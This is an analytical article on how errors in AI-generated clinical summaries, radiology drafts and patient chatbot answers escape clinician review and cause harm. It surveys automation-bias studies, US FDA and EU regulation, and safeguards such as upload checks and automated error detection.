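Here e is the share of outputs with a serious error, m is the chance that everyone misses it, a is the chance that someone then acts on it, and r is the chance that the action can't be reversed in time.

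A tool with a lower error rate can cause more harm if its errors are harder to notice. For example, a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year might choose between two tools. Tool A makes a serious error in 2% of summaries, but its errors are so plausible that doctors miss 90% of them. Tool B makes a serious error in 5% of summaries, but most are absurd and doctors miss only 20%. Tool A therefore leaves 180 errors in the records, and tool B leaves 100. If doctors act on 30% of these errors and one action in ten is irreversible, tool A causes about five lasting harms a year and tool B causes three.

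Researchers seldom measure the last three factors. They usually ask experts to rate the harm an error could cause. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, nearly half of GPT-4's summaries left out something relevant, but the average error scored only 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm. Three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher. The study had two models summarize 100 visits each, so a department with 50,000 visits a year could see several hundred such errors annually. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* also reports low harm scores overall for 100 hospital stays, although the model's narratives contained more errors than the physicians'.

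Doctors' own summaries can also be harmful, so a tool with a high error rate can still be safer than the work it replaces. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study at five London hospital sites. Reviewers checked 649 discharge summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini against the full records. They gave 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries a score of 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 26.2% of the model's. The gap was wider for follow-up plans (51.5% against 26.8%). The study was retrospective and the median stay was three days, so the model might do worse on long, complicated stays.

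### How a missing photograph becomes a diagnosis

Several readers can miss the same error. In a hypothetical case, a man notices a mole on his back and asks his clinic about it through an app.

1. His photograph fails to upload. His message, which says "photo attached", goes through, and the app passes it to a vision-language model without a warning.
2. The model describes a dark mole with an irregular border and calls it suspicious for melanoma. Asadi and colleagues warn of this very situation, and melanoma was among the diagnoses that came up often when they tested a model with missing images.
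3. Another tool summarizes the exchange as "Photograph shows a lesion suspicious for melanoma." The summary is faithful to its source, so a tool that checks faithfulness would accept it.
4. A busy clinician approves the summary, and "suspected melanoma" enters the man's record.
5. Months later, another doctor or model reads the record, which contains no sign that the photograph never arrived.

Models seem especially likely to accept an error at step 5. According to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026), errors in realistic discharge notes misled 20 language models more easily than errors in social media conversations. Models may also add to an error. In an experiment reported by Medical Economics (2025), chatbots repeated or elaborated on false medical details in up to 83% of simulated cases. A cautionary prompt made this less common but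 didn't eliminate it.

The man's melanoma scare is fairly easy to reverse, because a dermatologist will look at his back. The opposite error is worse, because if the model had described a harmless mole, he might not have seen a dermatologist at all. None of these experiments followed an error from the first step to the last, so we don't know how often one gets that far.

### Wrong advice and doctors' accuracy

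In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

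Physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in half the cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect performance on the other half, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

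The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
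| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions probably did less harm, compared with working alone, than the table implies, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column.

A third experiment did use unaided performance as its baseline. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI advice made the 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably ten times the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Whether the advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong.

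In a randomized study of 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

These experiments used far more errors than a hospital should expect from a good tool, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence from a randomized trial in practice. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. The researchers see this as strong evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. That may be right, but physicians who copied correct assessments from the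 chatbot would also write notes much like everyone else's.

### Drafts that saved time

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence from live care. At a health system with 12 hospitals, a model drafted a report within seconds of each X-ray, and radiologists could open and edit the draft in their usual software. The researchers compared 11,980 reports written this way with 11,980 earlier reports by the same radiologists.

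For radiologists who used the drafts, the average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. A control group of radiologists who didn't use them showed no clear change over the same period. Edits typically amounted to 31% of the words in a chest X-ray draft and 63% of the words in drafts for other body parts, so the radiologists were evidently not just approving the drafts.

Reviewers compared 400 reports that had started as AI drafts with 400 that hadn't, without knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This rules out a large loss of quality, though a small one is still possible. If 3% of ordinary reports contain a serious error, a comparison of this size has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points and could easily miss a rise to 5%.

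Huang and colleagues also found that radiologists had later corrected 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of the AI-assisted ones. These counts include only errors that someone noticed and formally corrected, so they exclude any errors that the drafts introduced and everyone missed.

In the same study, the model flagged 24 of 33 X-rays with an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. In its drafts for the other nine, it wrote that there was no significant pneumothorax, which a radiologist would have to overrule. The radiologists found all nine, though they described eight as small, suspected or uncertain.

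Two other studies found that AI drafts improved report quality. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports written with drafts averaged 4.36 out of 5, and the others averaged 4.12. A senior radiologist revised every report before anyone used it, which is more supervision than many hospitals can offer.

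The second study comes from Aidoc, which sells imaging software. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that specialists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had been written with the company's drafting tool. They found clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with the tool and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. The result is preliminary and shows a benefit only if both groups of cases were equally difficult, but it is large enough to cast doubt on any general claim that drafts make radiologists careless.

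Summaries can save time too. *AI Chart Summaries Cut Radiologist Workloads* (Yesil, 2026) reports that radiologists spent 17% less time on evaluation when a model had summarized the patient's chart. But the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to determine which of its findings are real.

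### Is a clinician in the loop enough?

Hospitals and regulators often rely on a clinician to review the output before anyone uses it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that tested this kind of review. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive either a standard discharge document or one drafted by a language model. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

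Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the record didn't support, but they corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. Wrong expansions look like ordinary medical language, so they are harder to notice than unsupported statements, which stand out to someone who has just examined the child.

Of these 44 errors, 20 reached the final documents. Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 documents to be seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but only 58 of the documents were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such documents could still be as high as about 5%.

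Clinicians who haven't met the patient may be worse at catching errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians read medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated cases. They detected 15.8% of the fabrications, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no better at detecting errors when the stakes were higher, which weakens the assumption that doctors will naturally check the most dangerous statements.

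Careful checking can also take longer than the time the draft saves. Huang and colleagues' drafts saved 29 seconds per report. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists needed 56 to 68 seconds to proofread the text of one report. The hospitals and tasks differ, but a second full reading would probably cancel the saving. Hospitals that introduce a tool to save time therefore give doctors a reason not to check its output thoroughly.

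Omissions take the longest to check for, because the doctor has to search the record itself. At a page a minute, a doctor would need two hours to read a 120-page record and see whether its summary left out a penicillin allergy.

Reviewing a model's draft can even introduce omissions. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports on a Korean study in which emergency physicians wrote 300 discharge notes manually and another 300 by editing a model's drafts. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, higher than the manual notes (4.03) but lower than the unedited drafts (4.34). Some of the cuts may have been sensible, since a shorter note is easier to use.

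Heavy use and user satisfaction don't show that clinicians check the output carefully. In a study described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians used the AI text in 57% of 384 hospital discharges, but the detailed safety feedback covered only 100 summaries. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes another tool that doctors found easy to use, although it regularly invented details and ignored most of the patient's record.

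Having a clinician review the output reduces harm, but how much depends on the type of error, the time available and what the clinician already knows about the patient. Review protects reasonably well against obvious fabrications but poorly against plausible substitutions and omissions.

### Patients who consult a chatbot directly

Patients increasingly use these tools without a clinician. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research showing that patients view 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does. One such patient, Morris Panner, the president of an imaging software company, asked a chatbot to interpret his results. It told him that he looked fine in general but might want to ask a doctor a question or two.

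A patient who uploads a scan is asking the model for a diagnosis, which is riskier than asking it to explain a radiologist's written report because no expert has read the image first. If the upload fails and the model describes a scan anyway, the patient is unlikely to notice. A radiologist might see that the description doesn't fit, but most patients can't tell a normal scan from an abnormal one.

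Even text-based advice works less well with real users than test scores suggest. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* describes a randomized study in which 1,298 UK adults each read one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to identify possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot and others used their usual sources. Salisbury (2026), apparently commenting on the same study in *AI medical chatbots*, writes that chatbots reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases when interacting with real people, despite scoring over 95% on a medical licensing exam.

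This may be partly because an exam question contains all the relevant facts, whereas patients don't know which facts matter. The patient with the sore throat might not think to mention that she has trouble opening her mouth. A photograph could supply some of the missing information, but this study used written scenarios, so it can't show how much patients gain or lose by uploading their own images.

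### Which outputs count as medical devices

In the United States, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) safety rules generally apply to tools that count as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how it interprets that exemption with a less strict version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

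Software has to meet four criteria to qualify. As Cooley and MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide* explain them, the software must:

- not acquire, process or analyze a medical image or signal
- work with medical information, such as lab results or lists of medicines
- support a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgment
- let the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently

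Software that fails any one of these criteria is a device. Most uses of vision-language models on images fail the first, no matter how carefully a doctor checks the answer. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the researcher Bill Lotter confirms that software that analyzes images directly is still a device.

The guidance is more lenient toward text. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes two examples. Software that produces "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" is not a device. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnosis falls under "enforcement discretion", meaning the FDA doesn't plan to enforce its device rules against it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*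 (2026) adds that this discretion applies only if a health professional is in the loop and the tool doesn't analyze the underlying image.

For the patient with the sore throat, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Output | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|
| Answer to a question about her throat photograph | Device |
| Question summary that draws on the photograph | Device |
| Draft report from her CT scan | Device |
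| Summary and diagnosis based on the radiologist's written findings | Enforcement discretion |
| Discharge summary compiled from written notes | Not a device |
| Chatbot that explains the CT report to her | Not covered by this exemption |

The last row differs because the exemption covers only software for health professionals. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* notes that the FDA's separate policies on software for patients and caregivers still apply.

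Some companies are now taking tools that draft text from medical images through the FDA's device process. Aidoc's tool for chest X-rays received the agency's "breakthrough device" designation in June 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), and its competitor Harrison.ai announced the same designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company faster access to FDA reviewers but does not permit it to sell the product.

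The European Union bases its rules on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an outside body. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in such devices. These were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest.

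In Britain, it is less clear whether summary tools count as medical devices. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports senior doctors' concerns about a tool that a London hospital trust is piloting. iatroX's *AI Discharge Summaries* cites a report of discussions with the medicines and devices regulator about whether the tool is a medical device.

### How strictly to regulate summaries

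Much of the case for light rules depends on comparing the models' summaries with doctors' own. If clinicians' discharge summaries are as flawed as the London study suggests, a long approval process would leave patients with the worse summaries for longer. Developers also update their models every few months, so an approval could be out of date before a hospital installed the product. Unlike a scan reading, a summary comes from text that any doctor can consult.

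In a 2024 *JAMA* article, "AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy", Goodman, Yi and Morgan argued that even an accurate summary can influence a doctor through its emphasis and wording, and that summarization tools could reach clinics without FDA review. They called for clinical testing and standards for summaries.

Later experiments have strengthened their argument. The exemption assumes that a professional can review the basis for the software's output, but a doctor who could reread the whole record wouldn't need a summary. Dividing software by whether it handles images or text also doesn't separate high risk from low risk. A model that drops a penicillin allergy from a discharge summary is not a device, even though one that labels a harmless skin spot from a photograph is.

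Requiring full device approval for every summarizing tool would probably do more harm than good, because existing summaries can be poor. But the evidence doesn't support relying on a doctor's signature alone. A sensible middle course would be to let hospitals use these tools without prior approval if they regularly compare a sample of drafts with the source records and publish the rates of serious errors and omissions.

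### Safeguards in use

Failed uploads are the simplest problem to fix. Ordinary software can count the images that reach the model and block the answer if one is missing, without relying on the model's judgment. It can also display the received image beside the answer and save a link to it in the record, so that later readers can check the image. These measures won't catch a blurry photograph or a picture of the wrong patient, so it still matters whether the model requests a better image.

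Asadi and colleagues suggest a further test of the whole system. A hospital could ask the same type of question many times with and without images and compare the answers. If the two sets look alike, the system isn't basing its answers on the images.

Linking each statement to its source makes fabrications quicker to check. Ashoo divides verification into three tasks: confirming that the source contains the claim, that the model has interpreted it correctly, and that the overall conclusion follows. A link helps mainly with the first. It can't reveal an omission, because a missing statement has no link. Software could reveal omissions by listing the important facts in the record and showing where the summary mentions each one, provided the list was complete. Adding the model's explanation is less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently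 reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice.

Automated error detection works well on text. In the proofreading study, people had found errors in 4.6% of 95,582 radiology reports, and the model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports and passed 99% of the others. Shen and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on emergency radiology reports in real use. It found 117 true errors, and 56.5% of its warnings were correct, which implies about 90 false alarms. If a radiologist needed a minute to check each warning, finding a real error would take less than two minutes on average, which seems worthwhile. Neither model compared the reports with the images, so a well-written report of a misread scan would pass.

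Warnings about doubtful advice can also help doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which cue helped. The approach also depends on the other models not sharing ChatGPT's mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could make over-reliance worse.

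Once a tool is in use, hospitals often track how much doctors edit its drafts, because the software records this automatically. But a low edit rate may only mean nobody is reading the drafts closely. In his account of the emergency department trial, Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the final documents to find surviving errors. Someone also has to check a random sample against the full records to count omissions.

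The sample must be fairly large, because finding no serious errors in 300 summaries would show only that the rate of such errors is probably below about 1%. The hospital should also repeat the check whenever the developer changes the model, because the old results may not apply.
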